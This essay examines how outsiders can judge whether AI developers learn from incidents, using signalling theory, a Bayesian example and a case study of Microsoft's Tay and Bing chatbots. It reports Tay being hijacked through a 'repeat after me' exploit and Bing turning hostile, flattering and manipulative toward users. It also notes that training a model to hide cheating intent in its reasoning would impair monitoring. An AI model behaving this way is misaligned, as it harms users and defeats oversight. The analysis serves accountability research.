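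OpenAI also appears to have given up more for the sake of safety. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it also says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. Most of this is the company's own account, written when it had good reason to look careful.

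How much a developer will give up to reduce risk can also depend on its rivals. InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common safety standards, which the company said would keep more cautious firms from falling behind. An executive may think a danger justifies slowing down if every company does so, but refuse to do it alone. If a rule then bound all the companies and the executive's company slowed down, the change would be what Levy called structural adjustment.

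A company may slow down after an incident for unrelated reasons. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic said it had decided, independently of any safety incidents, to delay the early training of new advanced models by six weeks. If that is true, the delay is not evidence that Anthropic learned from a failure.

So the statement is a good reason not to expect incidents to change what these leaders think about the worst case. They could still have changed how much they trust their tests or what consequences they expect to face, and those beliefs more directly affect whether a product ships.

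### Whether better behaviour is enough

People who use a chatbot have more reason to care what it does than what its developer believes. Argyris and Schön accept that single-loop learning is often enough. If a chatbot reveals customers' addresses in reply to a particular question, its developer can block the reply and check every new version for the same fault. When a failure can return only in the same form, these measures are enough whatever the developer believes. An automatic check may even be safer than relying on an executive who regrets the failure, because the executive can forget.

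A developer can fix a failure without forming a belief about its cause, but the fix may not prevent a related failure that looks different. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, and the developer adds a test for bad medical advice. The next version passes the test but praises a plan to spend a family's savings on lottery tickets. To write a test that caught both failures, the developer would have had to recognize that the underlying fault was flattery, which only happened to appear first in medical advice.

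Someone who cares only about behaviour could reply that the developer should adopt broader safeguards. OpenAI describes layers of protection arranged so that if one fails, others can limit the harm, and these might catch a failure that nobody predicted. This is a good reply, but someone still has to decide how many layers to build and when to hold back a product because they seem inadequate. Past failures can't determine those decisions, so they depend on how seriously the people in charge take the danger. LeMay, for example, had a national policy to follow, but his own view of the danger led him to think he should ignore it.

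Better performance can worsen a conflict between an organization's aims. Argyris and Schön describe a chemical firm that set up a research division because it wanted to grow. The division produced new technologies, but the firm could exploit some of them only by making consumer products, which it knew little about. Its managers also wanted predictable operations, so the more efficiently the division worked, the more growth conflicted with predictability. An AI developer that wanted both quick releases and thorough tests would face a similar conflict. If better tests kept finding faults, each improvement in testing would delay another launch until someone decided which aim came first.

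A change can also be an improvement at one level and a mistake at another. Khan and Jacobs give the example of Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on a battlefield. The weapons might count as correct simple learning if judged as an answer to the military problem facing Pakistan's planners, but they could be incorrect complex learning about stability with India. This is because they can prolong and intensify a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself frighten the other. India's work on missile defence similarly encourages Pakistan to build more missiles and decoys, and Khan and Jacobs think this kind of action and reaction can hinder more fundamental learning.

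An AI developer could make a similar mistake. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it states in its written reasoning that it intends to cheat. A developer that found such statements embarrassing might train the model to stop writing them. Its staff would then read fewer alarming transcripts, but the model might cheat just as often and be harder to catch.

Whether the word "learning" should cover only correct lessons depends on how the word will be used. Knopf is trying to prevent nuclear war, so he is most interested in lessons that lead governments to put stability first, and he wants rival governments to share them. Argyris and Schön prefer a neutral word, pointing out that Adolf Eichmann's bureaucracy learned to send its victims to the gas chambers more efficiently. They also distrust terms such as "pseudo-learning", because people usually apply them in hindsight, and nobody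 may know at the time whether a lesson is sound. The neutral sense suits AI developers better for the same reason, since whether a slower release was worthwhile depends partly on failures that never happened.

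## How can an outsider tell which kind of change took place?

Outsiders have to infer what a developer's leaders believe from what the company says and does, but people change course for many reasons. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that injuries at American mines fell once operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. The operators presumably already knew how many of their miners got hurt, so the rule is unlikely to have taught them that mining was dangerous, but it did let investors see the figures.

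Policy can also change because different people are in charge. In *Foreign Policy Change*, Haesebrouck and Joly (2020) review research on why governments change course, and the causes they list include outside shocks, elections and shifts of power among elites. Labour's election victory was essential to Britain's agreement, in the Saint-Malo declaration, to give the European Union a strong role in military crises, according to a study by Walsh that they review. The policy could change without the defeated ministers changing their minds. A company that replaces its chief executive after a scandal may change direction in the same way. But Simon argued that organisations can learn by hiring, so it matters whether the board chose the new executive because of what it learned from the incident.

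Beliefs can also change while policy stays the same, as Andropov's private view of Afghanistan suggests. In the late 1990s Moreels, a Belgian state secretary, tried to make a major change to his country's development aid and failed. Haesebrouck and Joly note that heavy bureaucracies resist change, as do governments in which many people hold a veto. A safety team at an AI company could likewise push for a major change and fail, and an outsider who looked only at the company's products would not know.

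An apology tells an outsider even less than a change of policy does, since frightened and unfrightened companies both issue one.

### Costly signals

Employers face a similar problem when they try to tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them, which Spence (1973) studied in *Job Market Signaling*. Applicants can't prove they are productive by saying so, because anyone can say it. Their education can show it, even if it taught them nothing useful, as long as less productive applicants need more money or effort to get the same education.

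In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers will get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2.

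Suppose the employer asks for 1.5 units of education. A less productive worker who got it would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, so she doesn't get it. A more productive worker would end up with 1.25, so she does. If the employer asked for only half a unit, everyone would get it, and the employer would learn nothing.

A company's apology is like the half unit. Blocking the launch of a popular product is more like the 1.5 units. Any company loses revenue by doing this, but one that thinks the product is dangerous also expects to avoid a disaster, so it expects to lose less overall. The decision is informative because of this difference, and a large expense alone would not be enough. If a rich developer spent a hundred million dollars on a safety institute to improve its image, outsiders would learn little, because the institute would cost a developer worried about risk just as much.

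Spence limited his theory to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers release products often, so a developer with a long record of candour might be believable without sacrificing anything. Signals can also be wasteful. If Spence's two groups are the same size, everyone would be better off if no one signalled and all earned the average wage of 1.5. Outsiders therefore shouldn't ask developers to make sacrifices that serve only as signals.

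Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to international relations and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, though he conceded that the logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

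A developer that delays a launch takes an immediate loss. If it publishes a rule that certain test results will stop a release, the rule binds it only if somebody will punish it for breaking the rule. AI companies do not always keep their public promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on pledges from 2023, and the scores range from 13.3 to 83.3 per cent.

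Some researchers have applied costly signals to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's in a brief for policymakers. Instalment costs fall due over time, as when a company accepts continuing verification of its systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can recover them later, as with investment in more interpretable models. One case study covers companies that release language models, and CSET warns that firms may think about these costs differently from governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reverses Fearon's game, so that a state with a decisive advantage in AI must convince a rival that it will hold back. A developer that promises caution has a similar task, although the players in this model are states.

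*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) is the closest work to this question. Rosenstock argues that a developer's statements of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if they accompany ethical behaviour reliably enough for others to count on the connection. Rosenstock also asks how hard each signal is to fake, and notes that signals that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. A developer could therefore sincerely hold a new belief but be unable to prove it without falling behind competitors.

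### Six tests

An outsider can ask six questions about a developer's response to an incident. They are rules of thumb, and a developer can pass or fail any of them for reasons unrelated to whether its beliefs changed.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Cost | What did the developer give up? |
| Persistence | Did the change outlive public attention? |
| Transfer | Did the lesson reach other products or other kinds of failure? |
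| Decision rights | Who can now stop a launch, and on what evidence? |
| Private record | Do court filings, internal messages and staff testimony match the public statements? |
| Stated cause | Does the developer name a mistaken assumption of its own, or only attackers, bugs or partners? |

The most direct way to apply Spence's idea is to ask how much a change cost the developer. When this test misleads, lawsuits are usually the reason. In November 2021 Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook, giving up a working feature. Eight months earlier, a court had approved the company's $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois. Allmendinger and colleagues count the shutdown among changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. A company that thought face recognition was harmless would have had much the same reason to drop it. The test therefore also has to consider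 what the developer stood to lose by carrying on as before. It can also miss a real change of belief, because the safer design is sometimes the cheaper one.

Journalists usually lose interest in an incident within weeks, so a measure that a developer still maintains a year later is better evidence of changed beliefs than one it announces the next day. But measures can also persist through inertia. Levitt and March point out that routines outlast the people who wrote them, and a checklist may survive only because nobody has deleted it. Persistence is the strongest evidence when the developer kept a measure even though it would have benefited from dropping it.

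If the measure disappears, the developer may still have changed its beliefs for a while. Weil describes research by Andrew Bennett on Soviet military interventions, in which leaders gave great weight to their most recent dramatic successes and failures and so tended to swing between strategies. A developer could likewise be truly alarmed by an incident and then stop worrying after five smooth releases. An observer who judges early, or who looks only for a dramatic break, could also miss a real change. Haesebrouck and Joly report that small, gradual changes sometimes alter a country's foreign policy most profoundly.

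Whether a lesson transfers to other products matters because it depends on how the developer explained the failure to itself. In the earlier example of a chatbot that praised a plan to stop taking medicine, a developer that saw only bad medical advice would test only for that, while one that recognised flattery would have a reason to check its other products before anyone complained.

This test misleads when spreading a measure takes almost no effort, as when one engineer can install the same filter on every product in an afternoon. It also misleads when every company adopts the measure at once, since they are probably responding to a new law or to each other. A company may also have good reason not to extend a measure to its other products, because some lessons apply to only one product.

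The test of decision rights is whether anyone who holds the new belief can act on it. According to Weil, Bennett argued that lessons have to compete within the policy establishment before a government adopts them. At an AI company, the competition is often over whether a concern is launch-blocking, meaning it is enough by itself to stop a release. If the safety staff can only write a memo while the product team can point to a chart of rising use, the product team will usually get its way.

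A company can formally give its safety staff the power to block a launch but make that power unusable in practice. A head of safety who has never blocked a launch may have had no reason to, or she may know that doing so would end her career. In another company, the chief executive might stop any launch that a trusted colleague dislikes, although no written policy requires it. An outsider who relied on organisation charts would overestimate the first company's caution and underestimate the second's.

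Spence's distinction between signals and indices, which he borrowed from the political scientist Robert Jervis, is useful for reading the private record. Job applicants can alter signals, such as their education, but not indices, such as their age. A press release is a signal. An internal message that an engineer wrote before anyone expected a lawsuit is closer to an index, because the company can no longer change its contents.

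But outsiders rarely see the whole private record. Lawyers pick the messages that help their side, and one engineer's worry doesn't show what the company believes. Employees who expect a court to read their messages also write more carefully. If the record contains nothing alarming, staff may have been afraid to write down their concerns. Lloyd Etheredge studied why the US government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, its disastrous attempt to invade Cuba in 1961, and one reason he gave was that "subordinates were at personal risk if they told the truth" (quoted in Levy).

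Admitting a mistake is risky for a company because critics and lawyers can use the admission. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that when journalists or regulators asked companies about an AI failure, the companies often blamed a third party or the user. In one case, an algorithm that predicts sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

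A developer that blames an outside cause is sometimes right, since attackers do trick chatbots. But the developer also had some view of what attackers would try, and an account that leaves this out doesn't show whether that view has changed. A company may also accept privately that it was wrong while its lawyers forbid it to say so, and a frank admission carries little legal risk when nobody is in a position to sue.

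The tests overlap, so passing three of them does not provide three separate pieces of evidence. A single lawsuit could make a developer withdraw a product, keep it off the market for years and apply the same restrictions to its other products. Developers can also learn what outsiders look for. As Rosenstock notes about signals in general, once people know that a signal earns a reward, they have a reason to produce it without the behaviour it used to indicate.

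### A worked example

Probability gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should count. One starts with the odds that the developer's beliefs changed and multiplies them by a ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if beliefs changed, divided by the chance of seeing it if they did not:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | changed) / P(evidence | unchanged)

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.30 probability that an incident changed a developer's beliefs, which gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The developer then apologises and fixes the product. It would do this with probability 0.95 if its beliefs had changed and 0.90 if they had not, a ratio of only 1.06. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to 0.45, a probability of 0.45/1.45, or 0.31.

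Some months later, the developer has a new version of the product ready. Users in trials prefer it, but the company's safety testers have doubts. The table shows what the observer should conclude from each decision.

| Evidence | Probability if beliefs changed | Probability if not | Ratio | Observer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and product fix | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
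| Developer blocks the launch | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Developer goes ahead | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.22 |

Blocking the launch would change the observer's estimate much more than going ahead would. On these numbers, even a developer with changed beliefs would go ahead more often than not, perhaps because testers' doubts are often minor, so one launch is only weak evidence that beliefs have not changed. Three launches of this kind would lower the probability of changed beliefs to about 0.10, if each were a separate decision. If no such decision comes up, the estimate has to stay at 0.31, however many months pass without trouble.

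In the same example, a lawsuit would make the evidence much weaker. Suppose the developer is being sued over the original incident and, even with unchanged beliefs, would now block the launch with probability 0.20 instead of 0.05. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the observer's final probability that beliefs changed is 0.475 instead of 0.78, even though the developer has blocked the same launch and given up the same revenue.

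The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting probability. A sceptic who began at 0.10 and saw both the apology and the blocked launch would end at about 0.48, while the observer who began at 0.30 ends at 0.78. They could agree about every fact and ratio and still disagree about whether the company had changed its mind. More evidence would bring them closer together only if developers with unchanged beliefs rarely produce evidence of that kind.

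### Studies of how companies respond

Researchers could replace some of these guesses with counts by recording what many companies did after many incidents. Richards and colleagues tried something like this with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly press reports about harm involving AI. In 2023 its editors began tagging official responses from the companies that had built or deployed the systems. By March 2025 the database held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, and the editors had tagged 163 of those reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses.

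The researchers read all 638 reports about those 48 incidents and found that 97 per cent of the tagged reports did not meet the editors' own definition. Some recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, while others contained remarks that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. Only five were official responses the company had volunteered. According to the researchers, companies said in these that they intended to learn, but not what they were learning or what they would do differently.

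This suggests that few companies pass the test of stated cause, but it can't show how few. The database relies on what people choose to submit, nearly all of it in English, so it would miss a detailed technical account that nobody submitted. The data also end a month before OpenAI's sycophantic update.

Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users. When Microsoft harmed another organisation, it opened an inquiry within a month, whereas users often got a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. If this pattern holds, the size of a response partly reflects how much trouble the victim can cause, which is another reason to be careful about treating a large response as evidence of changed beliefs.

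Allmendinger and colleagues studied companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies have more reason to take this source seriously, because those registered with the Commission must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misstatements. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident, and they checked whether the company had listed that type of risk, out of 24 types. Language models did most of the classification. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's agreement with a person's classifications was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

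In 950 cases, half of the total, the company did not list the type of risk before or after the incident. In 845 it listed the risk both times, usually leaving the passage unchanged or revising it without adding anything about that risk. In 99 cases the company added the risk only after the incident, which is 9 per cent of the cases in which it had not listed the risk before. Only 23 incidents, about 1 per cent, led to a revision that referred to the particular technology, product or harm. For example, Tesla mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature by name in July 2022 after a fatal crash. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents.

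The filings don't show that companies learn from only one incident in a hundred. A company that had already warned investors about a risk may have had nothing to add, and one as large as Alphabet may consider a single failure too small for investors to care about. The filings are better evidence of what a company thinks could cost its shareholders money than of what it thinks could hurt people. Harms to society at large, such as disinformation, hardly ever appeared in them.

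Even the 99 additions may not reflect lessons from particular incidents. Nearly two-thirds of those incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were all listing a wider range of AI risks. Disclosure rose across many types of risk after the release of ChatGPT, which the researchers take as a sign of a shared shock. A company that added a risk in those years may have been responding to the same events as other companies.

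The study, which has the best data on the subject, also leaves out private companies because they do not make these filings. One of them is OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

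## Did Microsoft carry the lessons of Tay into Bing's chatbot?

Microsoft lost control of Tay in 2016 and of Bing's chatbot in 2023, each within days of releasing it to the public. The second failure is a natural test of what the company learned from the first, partly because some of the same people were there for both. Satya Nadella was chief executive each time, and Peter Lee, who wrote the apology for Tay, still led research at Microsoft when Bing's chatbot came out.

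### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reported the company's claim that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours it was repeating racist messages and then, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, generating inflammatory conversations of its own. Microsoft took it offline about sixteen hours after launch.

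One simple fault was that anyone who tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay could make it publish whatever came next (Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016). The day after the launch, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills and mentioned no mistake by Microsoft.

Lee went further that Friday in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), where he apologised for the tweets. He still blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a specific vulnerability, but he conceded that his team had made "a critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. He wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users.

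Lee's team had filtered Tay's output, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, and he had thought this was enough. He then learned that the tests had missed an attack that was easy to find. This changed his belief about the risk, but only narrowly, since he described a single vulnerability and said that his team was working to fix it.

Lee still believed that developers had to look for such holes in public. To do AI right, he wrote, "one needs to iterate with many people and often in public forums", because nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. He added that Microsoft had to enter each forum with great caution. But the discovery that tests miss things could equally have supported the opposite policy. Another head of research might have decided to try a bot with five hundred strangers before releasing it to all of Twitter, since it could have undiscovered faults.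 Lee instead took the discovery as support for the view of public release he already held.

Lee's confidence came after Microsoft's success with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot released in China in 2014 and used by millions of people. According to Santa Clara University's comparison of the two bots, users confided in XiaoIce when they were heartbroken and often told it that they loved it. Lee wrote that this success had made his team wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a different culture. Levitt and March would recognise the danger of generalising from that success. Microsoft could learn little about how American Twitter users would treat a bot from two good years in a country that polices online speech, but those years probably made Tay's launch feel safer than it was.

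Microsoft re-released Tay sooner than Lee intended. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, this happened by accident during a test on 30 March, and Tay tweeted about drugs before the company shut it down again. Microsoft never deliberately revived it.

### From 2016 to 2022

The most obvious result of Tay was its successor, Zo. Microsoft launched Zo in December 2016 on Kik, a messaging app, where its replies were not public, unlike Tay's. Zo also refused to discuss politics and religion, but the filter was crude. Even a harmless mention of Muslims or the Middle East could make Zo end the subject. The filter also failed to block some offensive replies, and in 2017 Zo told a journalist that the Qur'an was very violent. Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had dealt with the fault. It closed Zo in 2019.

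Zo's filter was almost certainly a response to Tay. Zo came nine months after Tay and was the same kind of bot, and the filter covered the subjects on which Tay had been offensive. But a topic filter is a product fix that addresses only the bot's words. It doesn't prevent a bot that avoids religion from becoming hostile to its user for some other reason.

In November 2018, Microsoft published ten broader guidelines for developers of conversational bots. It advised them to guard against misuse, to pass the user to a human when a conversation went beyond what the bot could handle, and to keep a bot to its purpose. In Microsoft's example, a bot that takes pizza orders should not discuss race or politics. By the same standard, a search assistant should not discuss its secret wishes. Tay probably influenced this advice, though by 2018 Microsoft could also draw on plenty of examples from other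 companies' bots.

The link between Tay and Microsoft's broader responsible AI program is much weaker. Nadella published AI principles in June 2016, three months after Tay. Microsoft created an internal AI ethics committee, called Aether, in 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. In June 2022 it published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements for its own product teams. The examples it used to explain the standard did not include Tay. They were speech recognition that misheard Black speakers more often than white ones, synthetic voices, and software that claims to read emotions from faces. Google published AI principles in 2018 without an incident like Tay, and Microsoft would very likely have built a similar program without one too.

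These bodies had some influence on Microsoft's decisions. Eric Horvitz, who helped to lead Aether, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. Giving up sales is a costly signal in Spence's sense. But the advice concerned what customers might do with Microsoft's technology, not how Microsoft released its own chatbots.

In a 2017 newspaper interview, Nadella said that Tay had greatly influenced Microsoft's approach to AI. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in a 2019 book that the episode had shown the need for stronger safeguards. These remarks are weak evidence, because companies have a reason to present embarrassments as lessons. But Nadella also disclosed that he had written to the Tay team after the failure, telling them to keep pushing and that he was with them. Judging by that message, he wanted his engineers to fix the bot without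 becoming timid about experiments, which was also Lee's position.

### Warnings before Bing's launch

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature for its Bing search engine, code-named Sydney, for years before most people heard of it. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company began testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily, gave the company access to its next and much stronger model, which became GPT-4.

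By November 2022, users in India were complaining about Bing's chatbot. Fortune (2023) reports that it wrote to a user named Gupta, "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot replied that the attempt was futile and that Gupta was delusional or paranoid. Futurism's *Beta Busted* notes that testers posted similar complaints on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum more than two months before the chatbot launched in the West. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* doubts whether Microsoft acted ethically in releasing the product so soon after these complaints.

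OpenAI was also uneasy. According to Lokmat Times' summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the model's inaccurate and strange responses might take time, but Microsoft went ahead.

Microsoft was in a hurry because of Google. At the launch, Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year in revenue. Google held nearly all of that market. Neuron Makers' *Code Red* quotes what Nadella told The Verge about Google on launch day: "I want people to know that we made them dance." Months before the launch, in an October 2022 recording that later became public, John Montgomery, a vice president, told Microsoft's ethics and society team that Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, badly wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

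### Sydney

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023. The launch post suggested asking it to plan an anniversary trip or check whether a particular loveseat would fit in a Honda Odyssey (Microsoft, 2023). A person can finish most tasks like these in two or three questions.

Microsoft gave people access through a waiting list, so it could in principle let them in slowly. But it also moved people up the list if they made its products their default, which suggests the list was for marketing as much as for caution. Microsoft didn't limit how long anyone could talk to the bot.

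People found the factual mistakes first. ThePrint reported that when Bing was asked for an article about the Super Bowl that had just taken place, it described the previous year's game. Willison (2023) wrote in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that it then "started behaving extremely strangely". It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and scolded him for disagreeing. It told a student who had published its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's text) that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. In a conversation of about two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him, and that he wasn't happy in his marriage.

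Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* post on the first week came out the day before Roose's column. It reported that testers in 169 countries had given 71 per cent of the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person talking to it. It added that most people would never see this. It was considering adding a button to start afresh.

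The post also described people using the chatbot for "social entertainment" as something that Microsoft "didn't fully envision". This is very hard to reconcile with the company's past. Tay's whole purpose was to entertain. Microsoft's researchers had reported that XiaoIce sessions averaged 23 turns (a turn is one message from the user and one reply), well over the length at which Bing began to go wrong. The company's records already showed that people will talk to a friendly chatbot for a long time and about their feelings. Perhaps the people who built Bing thought of it as a search engine and never looked at those records. Microsoft had also spun XiaoIce off as a separate company in 2020, so some of those who knew its users best had left.

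Scott was unapologetic. He told Roose that the length of the conversation might have contributed to the chatbot's responses, that he was glad the exchange happened in the open, and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

### How long the limits lasted

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the change to a flurry of emotional, confused and indiscreet replies. Microsoft then began to raise the caps, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*, Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Digital Trends reported the increases.

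| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 22 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| Spring | 20 | 200 |

Microsoft first capped Bing conversations at a third of the length at which it said problems began. About a month later it had raised the cap to that length, and by spring the cap was higher still.

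Whether raising the chat limits was reckless depends on what Microsoft had done to the model in the meantime. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president who announced the increase of 8 March, said that engineers' steady progress had given the company confidence to expand testing. Microsoft raised the cap in small steps, though the cap once dropped from eight to six, apparently by accident. Nothing like the Sydney episode happened again that spring, so the engineers probably had improved something. Microsoft was also under pressure from users, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a backlash on social media against the first cap. Microsoft announced the first increase, and its intention to go further, five days after imposing the cap, and it might have waited longer if it had been badly frightened.

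### The dispute over the safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to catch this kind of problem. Microsoft has written that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021, and that the board reviews models above certain capability thresholds before their first release or their use in other products. GPT-4 was one of the models it reviewed.

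In a New York Times story that NZ Herald carried in June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, described a quiet test of a new Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval for the test. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider release.

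Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this. He said the India tests did not use GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

The first part of Shaw's denial has since proved false. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The article also summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said there that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

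Sam Altman had not told OpenAI's directors about the test in India, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the deployment one of the red flags that led the board to fire him briefly in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified about a similar problem in a deposition covered by Courthouse News. She said Altman had claimed that the safety board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT when it had reviewed only one.

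None of this proves that Microsoft broke a rule. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and the former directors had fallen out badly with Altman. Microsoft could argue that a small trial was not a release. It is also unclear from Microsoft's own accounts what existed in 2022. In one, the joint board's processes started in 2021, but Shaw mentioned only a predecessor of the board in early 2023. If a small trial did fall outside the rules, the companies' safety review did not cover the point at which members of the public first used a new model, which is when Tay had failed. If the rules did cover it, nobody enforced them. Either way, the board had little power over Microsoft's decision to go ahead.

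Shaw's mistake means that Microsoft's public statements about Bing's early tests are less reliable than they looked in 2023, when the company told reporters that the India tests had used "earlier models". It doesn't prove a cover-up, because a spokesman relies on what engineers tell him.

Whichever model insulted Gupta, Microsoft had seen that a chatbot of this type could become hostile to users. If the model was GPT-4, Microsoft released it anyway; if it was an older model, Microsoft then put a more capable one in the same product.

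### Did the lesson transfer?

Microsoft's defenders can point to several differences between Bing and Tay. Bing talked to one person at a time instead of tweeting to everyone. Tay learned from its users, so a crowd of them could corrupt it for everybody else. Bing's users could not retrain the model by talking to it, and no simple phrase made it broadcast their words. Microsoft also used a waiting list and published a paper on responsible AI in the new Bing. The April 2023 version (Microsoft, 2023) referred readers to the Responsible AI Standard and defined "ungrounded" answers as those that the search results and other sources did not support. When conversations went wrong, the company limited them within ten days. These steps are consistent with a company that remembered Tay and had prepared for a repeat.

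Microsoft had prepared Bing for a repeat of the attack on Tay. Lee concluded in 2016 that malicious people will look for holes, and most of Bing's safeguards dealt with malicious people or with wrong facts. But Roose was a journalist who kept talking without any malice, and Gupta seems to have been an ordinary user with a complaint. Microsoft could have drawn a broader lesson from Tay, that a chatbot with a personality will do things its makers have not imagined once enough strangers spend enough time with it. That lesson would have been a reason to find out how Bing behaved after an hour of conversation before giving a million people access.

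Scott would answer that nobody can learn this in a laboratory, and he has a point, because Microsoft would learn faster in public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in ten thousand turns hostile. A team that held a thousand test conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no hostile ones (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A million users with one conversation each would run into about a hundred.

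But a fault with the same overall rate can be easy to find. Suppose that only one conversation in a hundred runs past 15 turns, and that one in a hundred of those long ones turns hostile. The overall rate is one in ten thousand, but a team that held 300 long conversations would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one turn hostile (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Paid testers could do that in a couple of weeks. They would only need to suspect that length mattered, and Microsoft had better reason to suspect it than any other American company because of its experience with XiaoIce.

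The complaints from India do more damage to Scott's argument. Users there had already discovered the behaviour, so by February 2023 Microsoft could have learned of it without a laboratory, by reading the forum and taking the posts seriously. In the company's defence, every product attracts angry posts, and a handful among many is easy to miss. But the spokesperson told Semafor that insights from the India tests "helped to inform" the new Bing. If Microsoft was studying those tests closely enough to learn from them, it is hard to see how it missed the insults.

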